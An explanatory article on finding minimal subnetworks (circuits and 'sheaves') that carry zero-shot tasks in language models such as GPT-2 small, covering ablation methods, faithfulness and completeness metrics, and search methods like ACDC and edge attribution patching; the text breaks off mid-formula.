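# Minimal subnetworks that carry zero-shot task performance in language models

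## What is a subnetwork that carries a task?

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word) comes next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers learned in training. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on this subject, has about 117 million weights. A subnetwork is any subset of a model's weights, of the connections between its parts, or of both. Trained models contain very small subnetworks that can do a narrow task on their own. In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) kept 1 to 7 per cent of GPT-2 small's weights and connections and preserved 93 to 100 per cent of its performance on tasks ranging from grammar to factual recall. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing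 what counts as a connection and what counts as a task.

### The transformer as a sum

GPT-2, like most large language models since, is a transformer. It first turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model) called the token's embedding. A stack of blocks then updates these vectors. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which is a small network of artificial neurons.

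The attention layer consists of several parallel attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Each head computes three short vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. The more closely the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the larger the share of the earlier token's value in the head's output. An MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, a final matrix called the unembedding converts the vector at the end of the prompt into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. The logits determine the probabilities.

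Each head and MLP takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one part adds stays available to all later parts unless one of them cancels it.

Since the stream is a sum, one can write the whole of it out, or "unroll" it. Take a transformer with a single block, two heads h₁ and h₂, and one MLP f, and call the embedding x₀. Both heads read x₀ and add their results:

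x_mid = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)

The MLP reads this sum and adds a result of its own, so the output is

x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀))

That makes four additive terms: the embedding, one term for each head, and the MLP's. (The formula leaves out biases and layer normalisation, a rescaling of the vector before each read. Real models have both.)

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for turning the formula into a computation graph. Each term of the form f(a + b) becomes one edge from a to f and another from b to f. Here the nodes are the input, the two heads, the MLP and the output. Each head reads only the input, which gives two edges. The MLP reads the input and both heads, which adds three. The output node reads the other four nodes, which adds four, so the toy model has nine edges.

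An edge in this sense is one node's contribution to what a later node reads. It is not a wire with a weight of its own, and in an ordinary run it does not exist separately at all, because every part reads the same running total. To cut single edges, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, make the program keep a list of all earlier outputs and add them up afresh for each reader. Head h₂ can then go on contributing to the output while it no longer contributes to the MLP:

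x₁ = x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f(x₀ + h₁(x₀))

So removing an edge is a finer operation than removing a head.

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the query, key and value of each head separate incoming edges, and most work on GPT-2 small follows this convention. A head in the first layer reads only the input, so it has three incoming edges. A head in the second layer reads from 14 nodes (the input, 12 heads and an MLP), so it has 42. Each further layer adds 13 more nodes to read from. The 144 heads receive 31,320 edges in total, the MLPs 1,014 and the output node 157, which makes 32,491. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of parts. CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion weights, has 3.87 million by Bhaskar and colleagues'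 count. Even GPT-2 small has 2 to the power 32,491 possible subsets of edges, a number with nearly 9,800 digits. Testing them all is infeasible, so finding a good subset requires a search method.

The resolution of the graph is also a choice. Conmy and colleagues note that it could be finer, with a node for every neuron or every token position, or coarser. At the usual resolution, a single edge carries everything a head outputs, at every position in the prompt, whether or not it is relevant to the task. This is one reason to prune weights as well as edges, since a mask on the weights can remove part of the computation inside a node, which the graph treats as a unit.

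### What counts as a zero-shot task

Conmy and colleagues define a task narrowly, as a set of prompts on which the model's predictions show a noticeable pattern, together with a second set where the pattern is absent. A task is zero-shot if the prompt contains no worked examples and the model's weights are not trained further. Bhaskar and colleagues compare zero-shot and few-shot prompting on Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True) is". CodeLlama-13B gives the right value 82 per cent of the time with only an instruction before the expression, and 89.25 per cent of the time with three solved examples. Researchers usually give GPT-2 small neither examples nor an instruction, only a sentence to continue, chosen so that there is one right next token.

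Three such tasks recur throughout the literature.

| Prompt | Task | Right token | Wrong token | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | IOI (reference) | Mary | John | 50% |
| Raymond is selling this | BLiMP (grammar) | sketch | sketches | 50% |
| The capital city of Canada is | PARAREL (facts) | Ottawa | no single one | near 0% |

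Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced indirect object identification (IOI) in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generating sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. BLiMP is a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one point of grammar. Yu and colleagues use six of its 67 sets, all suited to a model that reads from left to right. Two cover reflexives ("herself" against "himself" or "themselves"), and four cover the agreement of a noun with "this" or "those". PARAREL is a collection of factual prompts built on relations such as capital, native language or manufacturer. Yu and colleagues keep the 12 of its 38 relations that have a unique answer at the end of the sentence, and discard every prompt that GPT-2 small gets wrong.

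On IOI and BLiMP, a prompt counts as solved if the right token gets a higher probability than one particular wrong token, regardless of the probabilities of other tokens. Wang and colleagues found that, across 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3 per cent of the time but gave it an average probability of only 49 per cent. A subnetwork that scores 100 per cent on IOI therefore always prefers the right name to the wrong one, but may not produce a name at all. The PARAREL score has a different limit, since it covers only facts that the full model already recalls.

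"Zero-shot" refers only to what the model does with a prompt. The search for the subnetwork may still use anywhere from 50 to 100,000 example prompts.

### Circuits and sheaves

A circuit is a subset of edges that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task, usually while the other edges carry substitute values. A sheaf, a term that Yu and colleagues coined and that has nothing to do with the sheaves of mathematics, is a subset of edges and weights that performs the task by itself when everything else is zero. One formula covers the edges in both cases. Let y_j be the output of node j, let s_j be its substitute, and let the mask m_ji be 1 if the subnetwork keeps the edge from j to i and 0 if not. Node i then reads

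Σ_j [ m_ji · y_j + (1 − m_ji) · s_j ]

with the sum running over all earlier nodes that have an edge to i. For a circuit, s_j is typically the node's output on some other prompt or an average over many prompts. For a sheaf it is zero.

Suppose that the one-block model receives the IOI sentence and that the subnetwork drops a single edge, the one from the MLP to the output. As a circuit it yields

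x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀) + f̃

where f̃ is what the MLP produced for, say, the same sentence with different names. As a sheaf it yields

x₀ + h₁(x₀) + h₂(x₀)

and nothing more. The difference can matter a good deal. The substitute f̃ holds no information about Mary, but it may well still raise the logits of names in general, because a name fits the end of both sentences. Wang and colleagues make the same point about averages, which remove the identity of the name that a head puts out and leave in place the fact that it puts out a name. A circuit can therefore lean on a background that the rest of the model supplies. A sheaf has to do without it.

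Yu and colleagues favor the stricter demand, writing that for nearly all purposes circuits "are not worth discovering if they cannot operate by themselves". That is a strong claim, because a part may do all the work specific to a task in the intact model and still fail alone if later parts depend on background activity that has been removed. "Enough for the task" has different meanings for circuits and sheaves, so a result about one cannot be assumed to hold for the other without a test.

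A sheaf can also have a second mask, over the weights. In the toy model, one might keep the edge from the input to h₁ but set most of the weights in h₁'s matrices to zero, leaving the rest at their trained values. The full mask has one entry for each weight and one for each edge, and researchers report two densities, the share of weights kept and the share of edges kept. The weight mask is optional. Chen and colleagues prune only edges and still call the result a sheaf, because what remains has to work with everything else set to zero.

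### Two lines of work

The word "circuit" predates these definitions and has changed meaning several times. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, used it for a set of features in an image classifier, such as detectors for curves at different angles, together with the weights that connect them. They thought one could read an algorithm off those weights. Elhage and colleagues used the word for two calculations within a single attention head. The query-key circuit determines where the head takes information from, and the output-value circuit determines what it passes on.

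Wang and colleagues defined a circuit as a part of the model's computation graph that is responsible for a behaviour, and their study of indirect object identification (IOI) established a method of tracing circuits by intervention that later work followed. They started at the logits and worked backwards. For each head, they replaced its direct contribution to the output with its contribution on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how far the margin between the right and the wrong name changed. A few heads in the last layers made a large difference, and the most helpful of these copy whichever name they attend to. They then used the same operation to find which earlier heads influence the copying heads, and continued back through the model. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven groups. By their account, it finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and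 outputs the one that is left.

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections and define a circuit as a subset of the edges between heads and MLPs. Wang and colleagues wanted a subgraph that people can understand, but an automatic search returns a list of edges, and what those edges do has to be worked out separately. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) openly accept this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They define a circuit as any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task, and add that the definition intentionally depends on the method.

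A subnetwork's share of the model also depends on what is counted, so a small percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the unit. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit are 18 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads. Wang and colleagues put the same circuit at 1.1 per cent because they count each head once for every token position. In Conmy and colleagues' graph, the circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3 per cent of the total.

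The other line of work began with compression. Engineers have pruned weights from trained networks since the late 1980s to save memory and computing time, and can often remove more than 90 per cent of them without loss of accuracy. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) asked why one could not train the small network from the start. They trained a network, removed the weights closest to zero, reset the remaining weights to their values before training, and trained again, usually over several rounds. In small image-recognition networks, the resulting subnetworks matched the accuracy of the full network in no more training time, at 10 to 20 per cent of its size or less. The subnetworks did far worse when they started from new random values instead. Frankle and Carbin therefore hypothesised that a randomly initialised network contains a subnetwork, a "winning ticket",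 whose structure and starting values together allow it to learn as well as the full network.

A winning ticket must be trained before it can do anything, and it then does everything the original network did. A sheaf differs in that it keeps the trained values and does only one narrow task of the many a language model can do. Later work came closer to sheaves. According to Yu and colleagues, Savarese, Silva and Maire showed in 2020 that one can extract a working subnetwork without retraining. In 2021, Cao, Sanh and Rush looked in pretrained language models for subnetworks that hold linguistic information.

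Bhaskar and colleagues combined the two lines of research by applying the pruning technique of learning a mask by gradient descent to the edges of the computation graph. Yu and colleagues then learned masks for edges and weights together. Pruning was originally meant to make models faster, but researchers in this field don't have that goal, and Conmy and colleagues remark that their own methods generally slow the network down.

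## How do researchers test whether a subnetwork is enough?

To test a subnetwork, researchers switch off everything outside it, run what remains on the task, and compare the output with the full model's. Whether the subnetwork passes can depend on how they switch parts off and how they compare outputs.

### Switching off one edge

GPT-2 small is given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". In a hypothetical case, a late attention head might add 4 to the logit of every name through its edge to the output node, and another 3 to the logit of Mary. The edge then adds 7 to Mary's logit and 4 to John's.

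To ablate the edge, the program runs the model on this prompt as usual but gives the output node a substitute for the head's contribution.

Zero ablation replaces the edge's value with a vector of zeros. The edge then contributes nothing to Mary, John or any other name, so it no longer favours Mary over John or names over other words.

Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over a set of reference prompts, which the program computes and stores beforehand. For their reference prompts, Wang and colleagues filled their IOI templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging spreads the extra 3 over all the names in the reference set. With 100 equally common names, each gets 0.03, so Mary and John both receive 4.03, which removes the preference for Mary but keeps the preference for names.

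Wang and colleagues avoided ordinary IOI sentences as reference prompts because one name occurs twice in every such sentence. Averaging over these sentences would preserve that information, which helps with the task. They also computed a separate average for each template, since the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another.

Interchange ablation, which many papers call resample ablation or patching, takes the substitute from a single other prompt. This "corrupted" prompt usually changes the words that determine the answer and keeps the rest of the wording. If the head attends to Nora in the sentence about Gary, Nora and Naomi, the edge now adds 7 to Nora's logit and 4 to Mary's and John's. Unlike an average, this is a value that the head produces on some prompt, but it can raise one candidate answer's logit more than the other's. If the corrupted prompt were the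 original sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, the edge would add 7 for John and 4 for Mary, pushing towards the wrong answer.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) write in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that mean and interchange ablation generally delete only the information that varies across the prompts, while zero ablation also deletes the information that stays constant.

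To test a whole circuit, the program makes the same substitution on every edge outside it at once. Some researchers instead run the corrupted prompt and restore the original values inside the circuit to see whether the right answer comes back. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets information from the original prompt travel along edges outside the circuit, so it is a looser test of whether the circuit is enough.

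### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for a circuit, and most later work uses some version of them. In these criteria, F(X) is the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name when only part X of the model is switched on, M is the full model, and C is the circuit.

Faithfulness requires the gap |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(M) is the full model's score on the task and F(C) is the circuit's. On IOI, where the score is the logit difference, the full model scores 3.56 and the gap for the 26-head circuit is 0.46, so the circuit scores about 3.10, or 87 per cent of the full model's score.

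A faithful circuit can still leave out much of what the model does. If a model contains two identical circuits, C₁ and C₂, and either is sufficient, then C₁ alone is perfectly faithful but is only half the mechanism. GPT-2 small has similar redundancy. When Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent because other heads copied it instead.

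Completeness is meant to catch such cases. For every subset K of the circuit, the quantity

|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small, so that the circuit and the model suffer equally when both lose K. In the example with two circuits, let K be the whole of C₁. The circuit has nothing left and fails, while the model still has C₂ and succeeds, so the gap is large. Nobody can check every subset. Even if one counts only the heads and ignores token positions, 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues therefore tried random subsets, whole groups of heads with the same function, and subsets that a greedy search built up to make the gap as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups gave small gaps. The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. By its discoverers' own test, then, the best-known circuit in a language model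 is not complete.

Minimality requires every node v in the circuit to matter. There must be some subset K such that removing v on top of K changes the result noticeably:

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

The test first removes the subset K because a backup head makes no difference until the heads it backs up are gone. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, although removing the least important one changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

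Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit without the backup heads and the heads that push against the right name. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so by that measure it looked at least as good as the full 26-head circuit. Testing random subsets of its heads was enough to show that it was incomplete.

Yu and colleagues replace the search over subsets with a single run. They remove the subnetwork and measure the accuracy of the rest of the model, the complement. This run exposes the problem in the two-circuit example, because C₂ is still in the complement and still does the task. Ideally, the complement scores the same as guessing, not lower. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, reported a complement that scored 21 per cent on grammatical agreement. Guessing between two words would score 50 per cent, so a network that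 picks the wrong one 79 per cent of the time must still hold information about which word is right.

If the complement (the model without the subnetwork) performs at chance level, that does not prove that the subnetwork contains everything specific to the task. Removing a part that all tasks need, such as an early MLP, would also reduce it to chance. Most papers now report density instead of the minimality test, but density measures only size. A subnetwork with 2 per cent of the edges may still include some that it doesn't need.

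### Scoring the output

The simplest score based on logits is the recovered logit difference, F(C) / F(M), which is the 87 per cent above. A more general version subtracts a baseline:

(L(C) − L(M′)) / (L(M) − L(M′))

L is any measure of performance, such as the logit difference. L(C) and L(M) are the scores of the circuit and the full model on the original prompts, and L(M′) is the full model's score on the corrupted prompts. A result of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than the full model does without the decisive words.

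In the IOI example, the score depends on which corrupted prompts set the baseline. If the corrupted prompts contain three new names, the model should favor neither Mary nor John, so L(M′) is about 0 and the score is 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87. If they instead repeat Mary where the originals repeat John, the model should favor John by about as much as it favored Mary, so L(M′) is about −3.56. If the circuit's logit difference is still 3.10, the score becomes (3.10 + 3.56) / (3.56 + 3.56), or 0.94. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 would score 0 on the first baseline and 0.5 on the second. Scores from papers that use different corrupted prompts are therefore not comparable.

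Besides accuracy, researchers use KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence), which compares two whole probability distributions. If the full model gives token t the probability p(t) and the subnetwork gives it q(t), the divergence is

Σₜ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

This is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they move apart.

The table below applies these measures to two imaginary subnetworks on a single IOI prompt. The full model's probabilities are close to GPT-2 small's averages. The last column counts every token except the two names as a single token, so the true values would be at least this high.

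| | Mary | John | All other tokens | Right name wins | Logit difference recovered | KL, two names only | KL, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 49% | 1.4% | 49.6% | yes | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Subnetwork A | 2% | 1% | 97% | yes | 19% | 0.30 | 1.24 |
| Subnetwork B | 0.35% | 0.01% | 99.64% | yes | 100% | 0 | 2.14 |

All three rows have the same accuracy. A two-way choice gives at most one bit of information per prompt, and it ignores both the size of the preference and what happens to the rest of the vocabulary. The logit difference shows that subnetwork A prefers Mary only weakly. Only the comparison over all tokens shows the problem with B, which prefers Mary to John exactly as strongly as the full model does but would almost never produce either name. A subnetwork that closely matches the full distribution will also get nearly all the two-way choices right.

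Yu and colleagues nevertheless argued in 2024 against Conmy and colleagues' use of the whole vocabulary. They expect a subnetwork to keep one ability and lose the others, so a measure that covers every token penalizes it for changes unrelated to the task. They also objected to averaging raw logit differences, because a few outliers can distort the result. They instead use accuracy and the KL divergence over the answer options alone. On IOI this divergence was 0.020, a figure that also appears in the 2025 paper. This measure corresponds to the second-last column of the table, so it cannot distinguish B from the full model.

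Their objection is fair if the task is to choose between Mary and John. It is weaker if the claim is about zero-shot performance in the ordinary sense, where the model has to produce the next word. The task then includes producing a name rather than some other word, and a low divergence over the two names is not evidence that the subnetwork does this.

### The dispute over zero ablation

Wang and colleagues rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output, and later parts of the model may depend on the average output as a built-in constant. They also found the results noisy in practice. Miller and colleagues warn that zeros can push a model far outside its normal range of internal states. If a subnetwork then fails, the cause may be that unusual state rather than a missing edge.

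Yu and colleagues replied that the noise reflects weak circuits and not a flaw in the test. They also argued that substitute values retain much of what they are supposed to remove. To show this, they ran GPT-2 small on normal prompts and on versions with the decisive words altered, and computed the cosine similarity between the two values on each edge. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For comparison, they also replaced the prompt with a completely different sentence.

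| Task | Mean ablation | Interchange ablation | Different sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (BLiMP) | 0.878 | 0.907 | 0.582 |
| IOI | 0.943 | 0.996 | 0.597 |
| Facts (PARAREL) | 0.951 | 0.960 | 0.556 |

From these averages, Yu and colleagues conclude that substituted edges may retain a large amount of information related to the task.

The figures do not establish that. An unrelated sentence already gives almost 0.6, so much of what an edge carries has little to do with the particular prompt. A vector can also lose everything that matters for the answer while its direction barely changes. Suppose that a head's output is the sum of a long shared component meaning "a name comes here" and a short component, at right angles to it, that identifies the name. Interchange ablation keeps the shared component and replaces the short one with another name's. If the shared component is 16 times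 as long as the short one, and the two names' components are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity is 256/257, or 0.996, even though the output no longer identifies the original name. The averages also include all edges, most of which probably carry no information about the names.

The substituted values cannot carry the answer, at least when the corrupted prompt has three new names. If the values on every edge are replaced, the model's output is the same as its output on the corrupted prompt, where nothing favors Mary over John. The substitutes can carry only what the two prompts have in common. Poorly chosen substitutes could leak more, as an average over ordinary IOI sentences would.

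Yu and colleagues are right that substitution leaves something useful in place, but this is the context rather than the answer. Whether a subnetwork should have to supply that context depends on how the task is defined. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One of their programs outputs, at each position in a string, the fraction of characters so far that are x. The program uses one edge from the input to an attention head only for the positions of the characters. Positions are the same in every prompt, so interchange ablation leaves them intact and the circuit does not need the edge. The circuit does need it under zero ablation, which destroys the positions.

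Conmy and colleagues tested three automatic search methods on such models and found that none fully recovered the correct circuit. The methods used or approximated interchange ablation, but the circuit counted as correct was the one that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues scored the methods against the circuit that interchange ablation requires, and adapted two of them to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly. For IOI, they similarly consider zero ablation suited to finding a circuit that includes the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation suited to finding the part that picks the name once that decision is made.

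In larger models, the type of ablation can greatly change a circuit's measured accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in Pythia, a family of open language models, using five sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The prompt repeats a run of five unrelated words, and the model has to produce the word that followed them the first time. In the three largest models, circuits found with interchange ablation had an average accuracy of 88 to 96 per cent under the same kind of ablation. Under zero ablation, accuracy in these models fell to near chance. Mean ablation gave intermediate accuracies, from 14 to 68 per cent across the five models.

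Such a collapse rules out the claim that the circuit works by itself, but it does not show whether the circuit lacks edges that do the copying or only the background that those edges depend on. Some subnetworks do pass under zero ablation. On IOI, Yu and colleagues' own search found one with 100 per cent accuracy under zero ablation that keeps 2.03 per cent of the edges, and another with the same accuracy under mean ablation that keeps 2.49 per cent. A search that trains under zero ablation can adapt to the unusual state that the ablation creates, an advantage that circuits found by other means lack.

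Zero ablation is the appropriate test of whether a subnetwork does a task alone, because it removes the contribution of everything outside the subnetwork. It is likely to mislead when researchers want to know which parts of the intact model distinguish Mary from John, and mean or interchange ablation is a better choice for that.

### How much the score depends on the test

Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation test: what value to substitute, how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes or edges, which token positions to ablate, in which direction to ablate, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made all six choices the same way.

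They then retested the IOI circuit. With the original settings (mean ablation of nodes, at the token positions that the circuit specifies), it recovers 87 per cent of the logit difference. Switching to interchange ablation or ablating at all token positions lowers the score, while ablating edges instead of nodes raises it considerably. Ablating edges at specific positions, which is closest to Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, gives a median well above 100 per cent. Some other combinations give scores below zero, which means that the circuit assigns a higher logit to the wrong name. The score is also higher for sentences in which the repeated name comes first, and it rises steadily with the number of prompts in the reference average.

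A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after taking the ratio of its logit difference to the full model's. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts and then took the ratio. The alternative is to take the ratio for each prompt and then average the ratios. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 6 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 4.8 and 1. The first method gives 2.9 / 3.25, or 89 per cent. The second gives 140 per cent, the average of 80 and 200 per cent. Miller and colleagues found substantially higher scores for IOI with the second method.

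Results vary widely between individual prompts. The middle half of the IOI prompts spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers recovered tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many single sentences. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think the variation is largely harmless. For single prompts in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they measured how far the normalised score was from 1. On one sentence about subject–verb agreement, this error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when they added more edges. Errors this large came from prompts where changing the words barely affects the full model's output, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. Without the division, the gap between circuit and model tends to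 be smaller on those prompts than on others. This explains the extreme outliers well, but it is less clear that it explains the wide spread in the middle of the range.

The division causes trouble elsewhere too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, give several cases from multiple-choice questions. On one of them the full model scores −0.04, slightly worse than indifference, and −0.16 on the corrupted question. A circuit that scores 0.10 then has a normalised faithfulness of 2.15. On another question a circuit gets −1.57. They propose a measure that treats overshooting and undershooting alike and stays between 0 and 1:

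1 − min( |L(M) − L(C)| / |L(M) − L(M′)| , 1 )

The two circuits just mentioned both score 0. On IOI with three new names, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.10 still scores 0.87. A circuit with a difference of 4.02 now also scores 0.87, compared with 1.13 under the older formula. The drawback is that the new score no longer shows whether a circuit overshoots or falls short of the model's behaviour.

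According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, scores can also be high because the test leaves on edges that the search discarded. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the edges that the search selected. Source-level evaluation, which they say most studies use, keeps all outgoing edges of any node that has at least one selected edge. In the one-block model with two heads and an MLP, the search might keep the edge from h₁ to the output but not the one from h₁ to the MLP. The MLP then gets a substitute for h₁'s contribution in edge-level evaluation, but the real contribution in source-level evaluation. A paper that reports the density of the selected edges next to a source-level accuracy is therefore reporting the accuracy of a larger subnetwork than the one whose size it gives.

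Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the effect using the edges that appear in the circuits for all five of their test conditions, which differ in how common the prompt words are. Depending on the model, this shared core had an accuracy between 12 and 62 per cent at edge level and between 51 and 99 per cent at source level. The difference between the two levels grew from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

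The 85-point figure is for the shared core, not a complete circuit. Complete circuits in the largest model already averaged 88 per cent at edge level, so source-level evaluation could raise that average by at most 12 points. Source-level evaluation inflates scores most when a set of edges is far from sufficient but touches most of the important nodes, which is also when a false pass is most harmful.

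A finer test can give a higher score. Miller and colleagues found that ablating edges raised the recovered logit difference for the IOI circuit, possibly because some heads reduce the model's preference for the right name, so cutting their extra connections can increase the difference. But a circuit that recovers well over 100 per cent of the logit difference also departs from the model's behaviour, and accuracy on the two names would not reveal this. Miller and colleagues recommend testing a circuit as its discoverers define it, with edge ablation if it is a set of edges and at specific token positions if it names them. For most other choices, they see no single correct option and ask researchers to report exactly what they did.

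## How are edges chosen by measuring their effect?

Researchers use ablation to find circuits as well as to test them, by measuring how much each edge affects the output. Several search methods score every edge by this effect and keep the highest-scoring edges. Some measure the effect directly, which is slow, and others estimate it, which is fast but can be very inaccurate.

### ACDC

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, starts from the full graph and removes edges, working backwards from the output. It takes a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ.

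1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts and store the output of every node.
2. Go to the output node.
3. Take one edge into the current node and replace its value with the stored one.
4. Measure the KL divergence between the full model's predictions and those of the reduced graph. If it has risen by less than τ, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
5. After testing every edge into the node, move to the next node back, and continue to the input.

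If G is the full model, H the graph as it stands and e the edge under test, ACDC drops e when

D(G‖H without e) − D(G‖H) < τ

Each test keeps all earlier removals in place, so the increases add up. With τ at 0.01, a thousand removals that each add 0.005 would all pass, yet together they would produce a divergence of 5. The threshold therefore controls the circuit's size only indirectly and is a poor guide to its final faithfulness, so researchers usually try several values. On IOI, a threshold of 0.0575 gave a circuit with nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. A threshold of 0.00398 gave 443 edges. This larger circuit included heads that make the correct name less likely, which the higher threshold had missed, but also several heads outside the known circuit.

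In another test, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 edges, all of them in the 262-edge circuit that earlier researchers had traced by hand, so it left out about three quarters of that circuit. Either ACDC missed edges that the task needs, or the hand-traced circuit contains edges that the task does not need. Conmy and colleagues warn that hand-traced circuits probably include some unneeded edges and miss some needed ones.

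The results also depend on which metric ACDC uses in step 4. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC separates hand-traced edges from all others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. With KL divergence, it scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on the year task. With the logit difference, it scored 0.59 on IOI, and with the difference in probability between valid and invalid years, it scored 0.46 on the year task. These task metrics probably did worse because they treat exceeding the full model's score as an improvement, so ACDC always drops the edges of heads that push against the right name.

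ACDC's main drawback is that it is slow, since each test requires running the model on all the prompts. It can skip the edges into a node that has already lost all its outgoing edges, because such a node no longer affects the output. Even so, Khadka (2026) counted between 3,401 and 19,940 runs per task on GPT-2 small in *MechRL*. Conmy and colleagues' coarsest IOI search, on 50 prompts, took eight minutes on an A100 GPU, and some of their finer searches took several hours. The search would take far longer on CodeLlama-13B, which has millions of edges and takes longer to run.

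### Estimating every effect at once

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used calculus to estimate each edge's effect instead of measuring it. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), takes an idea that Neel Nanda had proposed for parts of a model in general and applies it to edges.

Suppose that the edge from node u to node v carries the vector z on the original prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, and let L be a metric such as the logit difference. If one treats L as a function of this edge's value alone, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

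L(z′) ≈ L(z) + (z′ − z) · ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient, which says how fast L changes as each number in z changes. The estimated effect of corrupting the edge is then the last term, the change in the edge's value times the gradient. If the edge carries (3, 1) on the original prompt and (1, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), the estimate is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.2) = −1.2. Corrupting the edge should lower the logit difference by about 1.2.

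This saves computation because node v reads a sum. A small change to any term has the same effect as the same change to the total, so all edges into v share one gradient. One run on the corrupted prompt gives z′ for every node, one run on the original gives z, and one backward pass (the procedure that computes gradients in training) gives the gradient at every node's input. The scores of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small can then be calculated by multiplication. Syed and colleagues average each score over many pairs of prompts and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

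EAP cannot use KL divergence because the divergence is at its minimum before any edge is changed. The gradient there is zero, so every edge would score 0.

EAP separated the circuit's edges from the rest better than ACDC on two of three tasks with hand-traced circuits, and worse on the third. However, its estimates of the edges' effects are poor. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large as the real effects. EAP can still select edges well because it only needs to rank the important ones near the top. Running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept improved the selection further.

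### Where the estimate fails

The estimate can go wrong even when the metric is as simple as f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x up to 1 and is flat above that. Neural networks can compute this function as 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into 0. If the edge carries 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting it lowers f from 1 to 0. But f is flat at 3, so the gradient is 0 and EAP gives the edge a score of 0. The opposite error occurs if the edge carries 0.5 on the original prompt and 3 on the corrupted one. The gradient is then 1 and the estimate is 2.5, five times the true change of 0.5. Syed and colleagues saw this second pattern in the edges whose effects EAP overestimated most.

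Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed the problem with integrated gradients, an existing technique for finding out which input words matter to a prediction. Instead of taking the gradient only at the original prompt, their method, EAP-IG, averages it over several points between the two prompts. No sentence lies halfway between two sentences, so the program blends their embeddings. With x and x′ for the embeddings of the original and corrupted prompts and m for the number of steps, the score of an edge into v is

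(z′ − z) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL( x′ + (k/m)(x − x′) )

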